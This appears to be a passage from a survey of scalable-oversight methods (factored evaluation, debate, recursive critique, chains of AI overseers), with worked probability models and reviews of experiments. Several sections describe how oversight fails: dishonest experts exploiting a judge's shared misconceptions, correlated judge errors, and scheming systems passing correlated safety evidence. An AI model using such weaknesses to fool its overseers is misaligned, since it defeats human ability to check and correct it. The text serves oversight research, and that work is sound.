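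The numbers that follow are illustrations, not measurements. With $a=0.9$, a true tree with 4 steps passes 66% of the time and one with 20 steps passes 12% of the time. For 90% of true 20-step trees to pass, $a$ has to be

$$0.9^{1/20}\approx 0.995,$$

so judges may wrongly reject only about one valid step in 200.

Ought's trees had 4.2 steps on average. If all their steps had been equally likely to pass, a recall of 0.38 would imply that $a$ was about 0.79. Some of the steps counted as valid were badly written, so this figure reflects the experts' mistakes as well as the judges'.

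Dividing one probability by the other shows what a larger tree does to precision:

$$\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{false})}=\frac{a^n}{b^k a^{\,n-k}}=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^k.$$

The number of steps cancels out, so adding steps lowers recall but doesn't change precision, provided that $a$, $b$ and $k$ stay the same. With $a=0.9$, $b=0.3$ and one flaw per false tree, an accepted tree from a batch that is half true is three times as likely to come from a true claim as from a false one. Precision is therefore 75%, whether the trees have 4 steps or 20. A second flaw in each false tree would raise precision to 90%, so a dishonest expert has a reason to rely on only one.

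The point of splitting a claim is to lower $b$, since a flaw should be easier to see in a smaller step. Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be the chances that a judge accepts a true or a false claim when the whole argument is one step. With one flaw per false tree, splitting improves precision if $a/b$ is greater than $a_0/b_0$. It improves accuracy on a balanced batch if

$$a^{\,n-1}(a-b)>a_0-b_0.$$

Suppose $a_0=0.9$ and $b_0=0.6$, which makes accuracy 65%. If splitting the argument into four steps leaves $a$ at 0.9, $b$ has to fall below about 0.49 before accuracy improves. At $b=0.3$, accuracy is 72%. With 20 steps and the same $a$, no value of $b$ is low enough, because even judges who caught every flaw would reject so many true claims that accuracy would drop to 56%. But if $a$ rises to 0.995, 20 steps improve accuracy even when $b$ is still 0.6. Making sound steps easy to approve is therefore as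 important as making flaws easy to see.

Jain and colleagues' veto offers some realistic values, although their items were pieces of programming feedback rather than steps in a tree. If a sound step passes with probability $a=0.955$ and a flawed step with probability $b=0.69$, a four-step true tree passes 83% of the time and a false one with a single flaw passes 60% of the time. In a batch with equal numbers of each, precision is only 58%.

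More votes on each step can in principle raise $a$. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that keeps asking models for the next move in a long task until one answer is $v$ votes ahead. If there are two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability $p$, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^v}{p^v+(1-p)^v}.$$

For $p=0.9$, this is 0.988 with a lead of two votes and 0.9986 with a lead of three. The chance of getting all 20 steps right is 12% with single votes, 78% with a lead of two, and 97% with a lead of three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes very long tasks practical.

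By the same formula, voting can backfire. If $p=0.4$, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. *LEAD* (2026) found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the model must plan a long series of moves. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few hard ones o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made consistent errors more than half of the time, so more votes could not help. The gap in the tree about the film banned in China may be a similar case. If most readers make the same leap from the film to its politics, asking more of them does not expose the flaw.

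### Other ways of combining the steps

The weakest-link rule pays no attention to how doubts add up. Twenty independent steps that each have a 95% chance of being sound all pass a threshold of 90%, but the chance that all of them are sound is only 36%. Multiplying the probabilities takes this into account. For sub-claims $S_1,\dots,S_n$ that together establish a claim $C$ and are independent of each other,

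$$P(C)=P(S_1)\times\dots\times P(S_n).$$

If they may depend on each other, it is still safe to add up the doubts:

$$P(C)\ge 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-P(S_i)\bigr).$$

Both formulas come from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for judging safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies them to a hypothetical claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. It gives the three sub-claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If the step from the sub-claims to the claim is certain, the product is 0.43 and the sum of doubts gives at least 0.3. The weakest sub-claim has a probability of 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the weakest-link rule accepts a claim that the product rule rejects.

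Under the product rule, confidence falls as an argument gets longer. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 15 to 25 sub-claims held with "high" confidence combine to only "medium". They recommend using the final probabilities to compare arguments or find weak spots, not as absolute measures of safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. For a tree built from reasons, like most of Ought's, the product is also too pessimistic, since a claim can be true even if one of the reasons given for it is false.

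A similar choice arises when software selects among several solutions to a mathematics problem. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and a rule combines the scores into one number. Multiplying the scores favours short solutions. For example, four steps at 0.9 give 0.66, while ten better steps at 0.95 give only 0.60. The geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product, removes this bias and ranks the ten-step solution higher.

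In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) tested how much the choice of rule matters by deleting a necessary step from one solution in a pool of 32 and checking whether the software then picked a different one. Across 14 combinations of scoring model and test set, the pick changed an average of 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The gap between the product and the minimum (the weakest-link rule in numerical form) was about as large. The rule hardly affected the number of correct answers to the original problems. With the Qwen scoring model, the product and geometric mean picked different solutions to 216 of the 500 harder problems but found 372 and 369 correct answers, respectively. Either rule is therefore adequate for finding the right answer, but the choice matters when the argument must also be sound.

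An average lets good steps make up for a bad one. Nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.86, although the argument has probably failed. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean picked correct solutions slightly more often than the minimum did, but kept the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. The mean may have done better because the step scores were noisy, and a single wrong score can distort the minimum.

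Weighted averages are common when a model judge scores an answer against a list of criteria, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes. They suit criteria that each add some merit, such as clarity and completeness, but not a chain of inferences, where everything else may depend on a step that looks unimportant. Majority voting among steps has the same defect. In the tree about the banned film, one of the five steps is flawed, so a majority vote would accept the false claim. Voting makes more sense when several judges assess the same step.

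Judges can also be allowed to abstain. Akhter and colleagues labelled the sub-claims of Twitter rumours in two ways, using either Qwen3-14B, which also gave the final verdict, or a graph neural network trained for the task. The network was clearly worse at labelling, with an F1 of 0.46 against Qwen's 0.57, but it labelled 35% of the sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. When each sub-claim came with its own evidence, the final verdicts were almost equally good, with an F1 of 0.584 using the network's labels and 0.596 using Qwen's. Akhter and colleagues conclude that an abstention does less damage than a confident mistake. That is plausible, but the network's score of 0.584 varied by 0.12 between runs. The network also missed nearly all of the false sub-claims, which are the ones a checker most needs to find.

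### Judges who make the same mistakes

Ensembling works best when the judges' errors are independent. If $m$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. However many judges there are, $m_{\text{eff}}$ stays below $1/\bar\rho$. It describes how precisely the panel's average is known and does not translate directly into the accuracy of a majority vote.

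*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% if their errors had been independent, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time. Neither weighting the votes by accuracy nor using a standard statistical method for estimating each judge's reliability recovered more than 11% of the shortfall in majority-vote accuracy.

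Strong models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong models on their own still did better, at 93.3%, so a more independent panel can be less accurate. Votes from a single model are even more correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels made up of a single Qwen3 model, so ten votes provide little more information than one.

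Ought did not publish a correlation for its human judges. Their wide disagreement suggests that their judgments were far from perfectly correlated, but people can differ in confidence and still miss the same gap in an argument.

Errors on different steps can be correlated too, for instance because the same model checks all of them. The product $a^n$ then no longer holds. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limits that remain without independence:

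$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)\ \le\ P(\text{all steps pass})\ \le\ \min_i a_i .$$

With four valid steps and $a=0.9$, a true tree passes between 60% and 90% of the time, compared with 66% under independence. With 20 steps the range is 0% to 90%. The 12% above could therefore be much too low, because most true trees pass if judges' wrongful rejections all fall on the same few trees.

The same clustering makes false trees more likely to pass. If judges miss each flaw 30% of the time and their errors are independent, they miss all three flaws in a tree about 3% of the time. If whatever hides one flaw also hides the other two, they miss all three 30% of the time. Adding steps therefore gives less protection than the formula predicts, and detecting this requires some claims whose truth is known.

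### Sub-claims that fail together

Even if every judge were perfect, the sub-claims might share a source of doubt. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this problem central to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, their argument about using AI agents to research the safety of the next generation of AI. They imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of what drives an AI agent's behaviour, and they would all fail if that theory were wrong.

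Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that a scheming system has a 30% chance of passing each paper's tests, a harmless one always passes, and the two were equally likely beforehand. After ten independent passes, the probability of scheming is about 6 in a million. Now add a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes everything. The probability of scheming is then about

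$$\frac{0.1}{1+0.1}\approx 9\%.$$

Every paper may have stated its own uncertainty correctly. The mistake is in the multiplication.

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared doubts to agents having the same weights and training data, biases that human reviewers share, and methods and assumptions used throughout a field. Some of these links are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique. Others are harder to detect, since a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. A formula based on pairwise correlations, like the one for $m_{\text{eff}}$, would miss this dependence.

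They argue that existing protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to recombine judgments of this kind. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every part is true, so recombining the parts is simple. The objection applies less to Ought's trees, where most sub-claims concern a single review and the judges' own errors were the larger problem. It applies fully to a tree whose parts are probability estimates based on overlapping evidence. Barnes and Christiano's debates require experts to give the probability of one claim assuming another is true, but this rule only helps with links that somebody has already noticed.

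One option is to rely on a few decisive pieces of evidence, which have fewer links between them to track. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that the verdict then depends on trusting whoever selected the evidence. They also mention Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which claims depend on which and how strongly. But someone has to draw the diagram, and a judge who sees only one step cannot know that another step rests on the same assumption.

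## Measuring how accuracy changes with the depth of the tree

Each extra level of a tree gives the judges easier questions but more of them, so adding levels could raise or lower accuracy. Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth. It wanted judges to settle a wider range of claims with a depth-5 tree than with a depth-2 tree, and eventually to assess claims about whole collections of books. The January 2020 experiment was a first test of the effect of depth, because every root claim had a version at depths 0, 1 and 2.

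### Results at depths 0, 1 and 2

For each depth, Ought searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of the ratings | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted (true positives) | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected (false negatives) | 23 | 16 | 14 |
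| False claims accepted (false positives) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected (true negatives) | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Total trees | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The precision figures are weak evidence about the effect of depth. The search discarded any setting with a precision of 80% or less, so all three figures had to be high. The perfect score at depth 0 comes from only two accepted claims. At depths 1 and 2, 11 trees were accepted each time, of which two were false at depth 1 and one at depth 2, so a single tree accounts for the difference between 0.82 and 0.91.

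The totals don't match either. Ought said that it analysed 49 trees, but the counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51. The extra two are one true claim and one false one. If the 49 trees are a subset of the 51, the number of correct judgments on those 49 was between 31 and 33 at depth 1 and 34 at depth 2, so depth 2 was ahead by one to three trees.

Recall gives the best evidence that some tree is better than none. With precision above 80% at each depth, judges recovered 2 of 25 true claims at depth 0, 9 of 25 at depth 1 and 10 of 24 at depth 2. Compared with depth 0, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.04 for depth 1 and p ≈ 0.008 for depth 2. Both p-values are too low because they don't account for the search for good settings, but the gap is large, and the same search at depth 0 found almost nothing.

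The ratings of individual steps at depth 2 also contain some signal. Very weak steps turned up in nine false trees but only one true tree. The same test gives p ≈ 0.01 for this gap, again without allowing for the fact that Ought picked the cut-off from a chart. This shows that judges could find some bad steps in depth-2 trees. Ought published no matching count for depth 1, so we can't tell whether they found more than depth-1 judges would have.

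### Is depth 2 better than depth 1?

Ought wrote that its results do not show whether accuracy differs significantly between depth 1 and depth 2. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 51% to 76% at depth 1 and 55% to 80% at depth 2. The interval for the difference runs from about 14 points in favour of depth 1 to 23 points in favour of depth 2.

The experiment also gave depth 2 several advantages unrelated to splitting an argument into steps. Its top-step judges could read more text than depth-1 judges, and the experts chose claims with depth-2 trees in mind. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, compared with seven for each depth-1 tree. At the 1st-percentile setting, almost any one of those 32 judgments could cause a tree to be rejected, which may be why depth 2 accepted so few false claims. Ought remarked that depth 2 did not do much better even with the additional text.

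Depth-2 trees had disadvantages too. They had to pass four steps on average instead of one, and the expert had to write more claims, which gave more chances to write one badly. The net effect is unknown, so the true benefit of the second level could be larger or smaller than the 4.7 points observed.

A much larger experiment could at least rule out chance. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the accuracies at the two depths. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate claims at each depth, the number of trees needed per depth is about

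$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

With $p_1=33/51$ and $p_2=34/49$, this gives about 1,600 trees per depth. (Using the rounded values 0.65 and 0.69 would give about 2,200, because rounding noticeably changes such a small difference.) At Ought's rate of judgments per tree, the two depths together would take about 60,000 judgments, compared with the 2,722 it collected for all three depths.

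Testing the same claims at both depths requires fewer claims. The number needed then depends on how often one depth gets a claim right and the other gets it wrong. If that happens for 20% of claims, about 710 claims are enough, and if 10%, about 360. Ought used the same claims at every depth, but the totals in its table don't show which trees changed from wrong to right, so nobody can run the paired test from the table alone.

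Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer trees. With separate claims, about 330 trees per depth would be enough to detect a rise from 65% to 75%, and about 70 would be enough for a rise to 85%. The experiment, with around 50 trees per depth, had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 23 points at depth 2. It would usually have missed a useful improvement of five or ten points.

### Designing a better test

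Ought recommended independently chosen root claims, equal reading limits and preregistration, which means publishing the experiment's plan before collecting data. The plan should fix the number of judgments per step and the judges' instructions, both of which varied during Ought's experiment. It should also name one main measure, so that nobody can choose among precision, recall and accuracy afterwards.

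Fixing one percentile and threshold in advance for every depth would lower recall on deeper trees even if the judges were just as good, because a tree with more steps has more chances to fail. It would be fairer to tune the pair separately at each depth to the same rate of false acceptances, and then score new trees. Another option is to skip the threshold, use the rating of the weakest step as the tree's score, and measure how often a random true claim scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 50% on this measure at any depth.

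The experimenter also has to assign the depth rather than let the system choose it. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that splits a claim further only when the evidence found so far is too unreliable, up to a depth of 5. This is a sensible way to save work, but comparing accuracy across the resulting trees would be misleading because harder claims get deeper trees. The paper's experiments vary the search tools, not the depth, so the system's good overall results are not evidence that deep trees help.

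Two further conditions would help to explain any gain in accuracy. In the first, a single judge would read the entire depth-2 tree. Each of its three or so sub-claims comes with its own quotations, so the tree contains more of the source text than a depth-1 tree. That is a legitimate advantage, because the method is meant to let a group use more evidence than any one member reads. But if the single judge did as well as the group, the gain would come from the extra text rather than from dividing the work. In the second condition, 32 judges instead of seven would evaluate a depth-1 tree, to separate the effect of depth from the effect of collecting more opinions.

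Ought also suspected that depths 1 and 2 might be too similar to show a difference, and suggested comparing one of them with a larger depth. The difficulty is cost. A full tree of width $w$ and depth $d$ has

$$1+w+w^2+\dots+w^{d-1}$$

steps. At the average width of Ought's trees, 3.2, a depth-3 tree has about 15 steps and a depth-5 tree about 156. With 7.5 judgments per step, one depth-5 tree would need nearly 1,200 judgments, three quarters of what Ought collected for all 49 of its depth-2 trees.

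### Deeper argument trees with language models

Software judges make such experiments affordable, and several papers have varied the depth of an argument this way, though not all use the same definition of depth.

In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use "depth" in nearly the same sense as Ought. A model writes one argument for each root claim and one against it. At depth 2, each of those arguments gets its own argument for and against. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then picks the more persuasive argument in each opposing pair. A formula combines these comparisons with a separate rating of each argument and carries the scores up to the root. An older method, ArgLLM, builds the same kind of tree without the comparisons.

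The claims came from medical examinations, general-knowledge questions and a collection of common misconceptions, about 500 from each. The table averages the published accuracies over the three sources and over five models that wrote the arguments. The depth-0 figure is the judge's accuracy when it simply answered yes or no.

| Method | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 79.5% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
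| ART | 79.5% | 69.0% | 56.3% |

ART's accuracy fell by nearly 13 points when the tree had a second level, and it fell in all 15 combinations of model and source, by between 5 and 21 points. ArgLLM's accuracy barely changed. Since both methods used the same judge and the same kind of tree, ART's way of combining scores is a likelier cause of the drop than the extra level itself. When there is one argument on each side, the winner of a single comparison gets the entire relative score, so a wrong choice near the bottom of the tree may strongly affect the scores further up.

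Wadhwa and colleagues recommend widening the tree instead, with two arguments on each side. But this raised ART's accuracy over the smallest tree by an average of only 0.1 points, with gains in nine combinations and losses in six.

The depth-0 results are a bigger problem for both methods, because the judge was more accurate on its own than with any of these trees, deep or wide. Four of the five writers were smaller models than the judge, and all of them argued from memory, without documents, so they could give it little new information. Even when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the arguments itself, accuracy under ART fell from 79.5% at depth 0 to 74.7% at depth 1 and 59.1% at depth 2. In Ought's experiment, judges could only guess whether the root claims were true, so there was room for the trees to improve their accuracy. Here the judge already knew many of the answers, so we can learn little from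 this experiment about judges who don't.

### Following an objection further down

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations in scientific papers that their authors have not admitted. Five model critics, each with a speciality such as methodology or fairness, raise one concern each. Another model replies on behalf of the paper's authors, and the critic then revises or withdraws the concern. If the concern survives and seems to hide a deeper problem, a moderator can split it into up to two narrower concerns, which go through the same exchange. Depth is the number of times the system may split a concern in this way.

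A separate model checked the system's concerns about 100 papers against limitations that peer reviewers or later papers had pointed out. Coverage is the share of these known limitations that appear among the system's top ten concerns. Precision is the share of the system's concerns that match a known limitation. Some versions also had a final review of all surviving concerns, so only rows with the same review setting are comparable.

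| Depth | Final review | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| 1 | No | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| 1 | Yes | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| 2 | Yes | 37.4% | 22.1% |

The first round of splitting, to depth 1, more than doubled coverage and improved precision. The second, to depth 2, nearly tripled the number of narrower concerns, from 5.2 to 14.8 per paper, but added only 1.3 points of coverage and almost halved precision. The designers therefore stop at depth 1. They found that at depth 2 the models split concerns that were already specific into narrow or overlapping pieces.

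Precision can fall here without more of the concerns being false, because each known limitation can match only one concern. A system that lists 15 concerns about a paper with six known limitations can't score above 40%. When the researchers examined 100 unmatched concerns from the depth-1 system, they classified 40 as real but more specific than the known limitation, 27 as plausible but unrecorded, 20 as limitations the paper had already admitted, and only 13 as plainly incorrect. They did this classification themselves and might have been generous, but part of the drop at depth 2 probably comes from the scoring. The extra concerns would still take up a reader's time and add very little new information.

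The narrower concerns here also differ from the sub-claims in Ought's trees, which support the claim above them. Each concern is a new accusation that can stand without its parent, so a bad one clutters the list but doesn't overturn a verdict.

### Criticism of criticism, with human judges

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, ran a later test of depth that included people. Its levels are successive rounds of criticism. At the first level, a participant answers an exam question. At the next, another person critiques two such answers by comparing them, then gives their own answer. A third person reads both answers and two of these critiques before answering, and so on. The test is based on the idea that judging a critique may be easier than writing one.

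The 32 participants were graduates, most of them experienced at labelling data. They worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions covering English, mathematics, Chinese, visual puzzles and the Chinese civil-service examination. Average accuracy rose at each level, but so did the work behind each verdict, because one critique of critiques requires two answers and two critiques first. Wen and colleagues therefore also took majority votes among enough lower-level judgments to match that work.

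| Level | One judgment | Majority vote with matched effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 64.3% | 75.8% |
| Critique of answers | 75.7% | 78.8% |
| Critique of critiques | 80.3% | 80.3% |

Two rounds of criticism appear to raise accuracy by 16 points, but the gain is 4.5 points when effort is matched. Asking five people the question and taking a vote produces most of the improvement. The third level's remaining advantage over the second is 1.6 points, or about five questions out of 320, which could easily be chance. Ought's comparison did not control for effort, even though its depth-2 trees received more than four times as many judgments as its depth-1 trees.

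A further round, on English and mathematics only, brought accuracy to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics. These results were 4.2 and 2.6 points above the best vote among critiques of critiques, a difference of two or three questions in each set. Participants became more confident at higher levels and usually took no longer, although they had more to read.

By contrast, when models wrote the answers and critiques and a person judged only the last level, Wen and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the first level of material. They used two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on harder mathematics and English questions. On average, participants got 39% right when they answered alone, 62% after reading two model answers, and 64% after also reading two critiques. A further round of critiques left the average at 64%, and accuracy fell in three of the four combinations of model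 and subject.

When models did everything, extra levels helped little, partly because a judge that can't tell good criticism from bad gains nothing from another round of it. When Qwen2.5-14B had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time at the first round of criticism, 55.7% at the second and 52.3% at the third. When both answers were wrong, it almost never found the right answer at any level. These are small models from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

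The flattening resembles a result from Elasky and colleagues' debates, in which later speeches also made no detectable difference. But critics in the recursive criticism experiments see everything below their own level, so they have more to read with each round. Factored evaluation adds levels to avoid this, so it could keep improving at depths where recursive criticism no longer does.

### Chains of overseers

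*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies depth in another sense. Suppose people trust a weak AI system and want to control a much stronger one. They could have the weak system oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Depth is the number of oversight steps in this chain.

The paper treats each step as a game that either the overseer or the system under oversight wins. Players have Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. With $G_j$ for the overseer's rating at step $j$ and $H_j$ for the other side's, and with success required at every step, the chance that the whole chain works is

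$$p_{\text{win}}(n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}.$$

More steps make each gap smaller but add another factor to the product, which is much the same trade-off as in a claim tree.

An example shows how these two effects trade off. Suppose that the final system is 500 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, and that a point of general ability is worth a point of skill to either side. Let $A$ be the overseer's advantage, in points, when the two sides are equally able. If the 500 points are split into $n$ equal steps, the overseer is behind by $500/n-A$ points at each step. The formula gives the following chances of success.

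| Oversight steps | $A=200$ | $A=600$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 64% |
| 2 | 18% | 78% |
| 3 | 16% | 79% |
| 5 | 11% | 76% |
| 10 | 3% | 66% |

The first column uses the values from one of the paper's illustrations. In both columns, success is more likely with a few steps than with one, but becomes less likely as more steps are added. This is because the overseer sometimes loses to an equal however small the steps are, and it faces that risk at every step. With $A=200$ the overseer loses to an equal 24% of the time, so a long chain is very unlikely to succeed.

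To estimate realistic values, Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which involved social deduction, hidden flaws in code and a simulated escape. Debate did best because stronger models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at deceiving the judge. These estimates depend on a simple model of skill and on games far easier than real oversight.

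The calculation is about chains of AI systems, so its best number of steps doesn't apply to claim trees. But the error that remains when a step is as easy as anyone can make it is important in both cases. Ought never measured this error for its judges. It suggested starting with arguments about arithmetic, which would be an easy way to measure it, since the experimenter could make each step trivial and see how often people still get it wrong.

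## Checking one path through a large tree instead of every step

If every claim in a tree has $q$ sub-claims and the tree has depth $d$, there are $q^d$ leaves, the claims at the bottom that a judge can check directly. With $q=4$ and $d=5$ there are 1,024 leaves, and every further level multiplies the number by four. Ought encountered this growth in its 2019 game, where one tree was still unfinished after more than two months.

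Ought responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answer everywhere else. Ought's update gives no results for games under this rule. But debate also follows only one path, and there is a simple argument for why this can work.

### Why one leaf can be enough

Suppose an expert supports a root claim with sub-claims that together imply it. If the root claim is false, at least one sub-claim must be false, and an opponent who knows which one can point to it.

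The expert must then defend that false sub-claim with further sub-claims. If these imply it, at least one of them must also be false, and the opponent points to that one. After $d$ choices the opponent reaches a false leaf. The judge checks it, finds it false and rejects the root claim. If the root claim is true, an honest expert can support it with true sub-claims at every level, so every path ends at a true leaf and the claim survives the check.

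In the tree with $q=4$ and $d=5$, the opponent makes five choices and the judge checks one leaf out of 1,024. The expert has to write down only 20 sub-claims instead of 1,364. At depth 10 the full tree has more than a million leaves, but the opponent makes only ten choices.

The judge can ignore the other leaves because the opponent wants to win. An opponent who knew of a false leaf would have chosen the path to it, so a path that ends at a true leaf is evidence that there was no false one to find. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best first move depends on more continuations than anyone could examine. But one game between two strong players is evidence about which moves were good, and a novice can count the score at the end.

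The argument fails if the sub-claims would not establish the claim above them, as in the tree about the film banned in China. The opponent must then be able to dispute the step from the sub-claims to that claim. Barnes and Christiano's rules allow this, and the judge checks that step instead of a leaf.

Judges must also accept that one successful objection defeats the whole argument. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an opposing argument unanswered, but here a debater needs to answer only one. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who hears a moving point and a weak one will keep believing the moving one after the weak one is refuted, and they expect judges to need explicit instructions about this.

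### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose that a judge gets each leaf wrong 1% of the time, at random. If the judge checks one leaf, the verdict is wrong 1% of the time. If the judge checks all 1,024 leaves under the weakest-link rule, a true root claim passes with probability

$$0.99^{1024}\approx 0.00003,$$

or about once in 30,000 attempts. For 99% of true claims to pass, the judge could make no more than about one mistake per 100,000 leaves.

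This comparison makes checking a single path look more reliable than it is, because the opponent chooses the leaf. Suppose instead that the judge always gets the same 1% of leaves wrong, perhaps because of a common misconception. The tree for a true claim then contains about ten leaves that the judge would reject, and a dishonest opponent who knows the judge well needs only one of them, so the verdict on a true claim could be wrong nearly every time. Asking several judges about the leaf is practical when there is only one to check, but it won't help if they share the misconception.

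Wrong verdicts can do further damage when used as training feedback. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model two debaters who answer a series of questions and learn only from the judge's verdicts, never from the right answers. For any fixed number $m$ above 1, there are learning problems on which the best learner makes at most $m$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, every learner makes on the order of $mk$ mistakes on these problems. With $m=10$ and five wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 50. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a long run with $k$ wrong labels need not lead to many more than $k$ mistakes. The proof concerns worst cases, so it doesn't establish how sensitive a typical debate would be.

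### What debate could settle in theory

The best-known theoretical result about debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If an expert may offer one statement, the judge can also settle problems in NP, such as a very large Sudoku, where a solution is easy to check but may be hard to find.

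An opponent's reply extends the range further. The expert now needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply. With more turns, the condition for the expert to win is

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\ H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=1,$$

where $q$ is now the question, $H$ is the judge's decision, $\exists$ means "there is a statement" and $\forall$ means "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

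The halving in OpenAI's toy debate about primes also lets a weak judge settle disputes on a far larger scale. Suppose an expert claims there are 78,499 primes up to a million, when there are really 78,498. The opponent asks for the number in the first half. If the expert correctly says 41,538, the claimed total implies 36,961 in the second half, which is one too many. The opponent picks the second half, the expert splits that in two, and so on. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and then test whether that number is prime.

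Addition is an ideal case for checking one path, because an error in the total must come from an error in one of the halves. Claims about chance events are harder to check this way. If an expert claims that a fair coin came up heads 100 times in a row, no single toss is implausible, so following one path down to one toss doesn't reveal how unlikely the whole sequence is. Irving and colleagues point out this problem for simulations with random steps and leave it unsolved.

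They also describe the PSPACE result as an analogy, and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in that class. The proof assumes that the experts have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes an error. Lechner and colleagues add that a winning strategy may exist without debaters ever learning it. They also expect AI systems' advantage over people to come less from raw computation than from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned, and the complexity classes do not measure that knowledge.

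### An early test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tried the idea in 2018 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen bright pixels. Two software players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a bright pixel. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the false digit could choose misleading pixels.

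In one version, the liar had to commit to a specific wrong digit at the start. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table shows the share of images for which the judge chose the correct digit.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, no commitment | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

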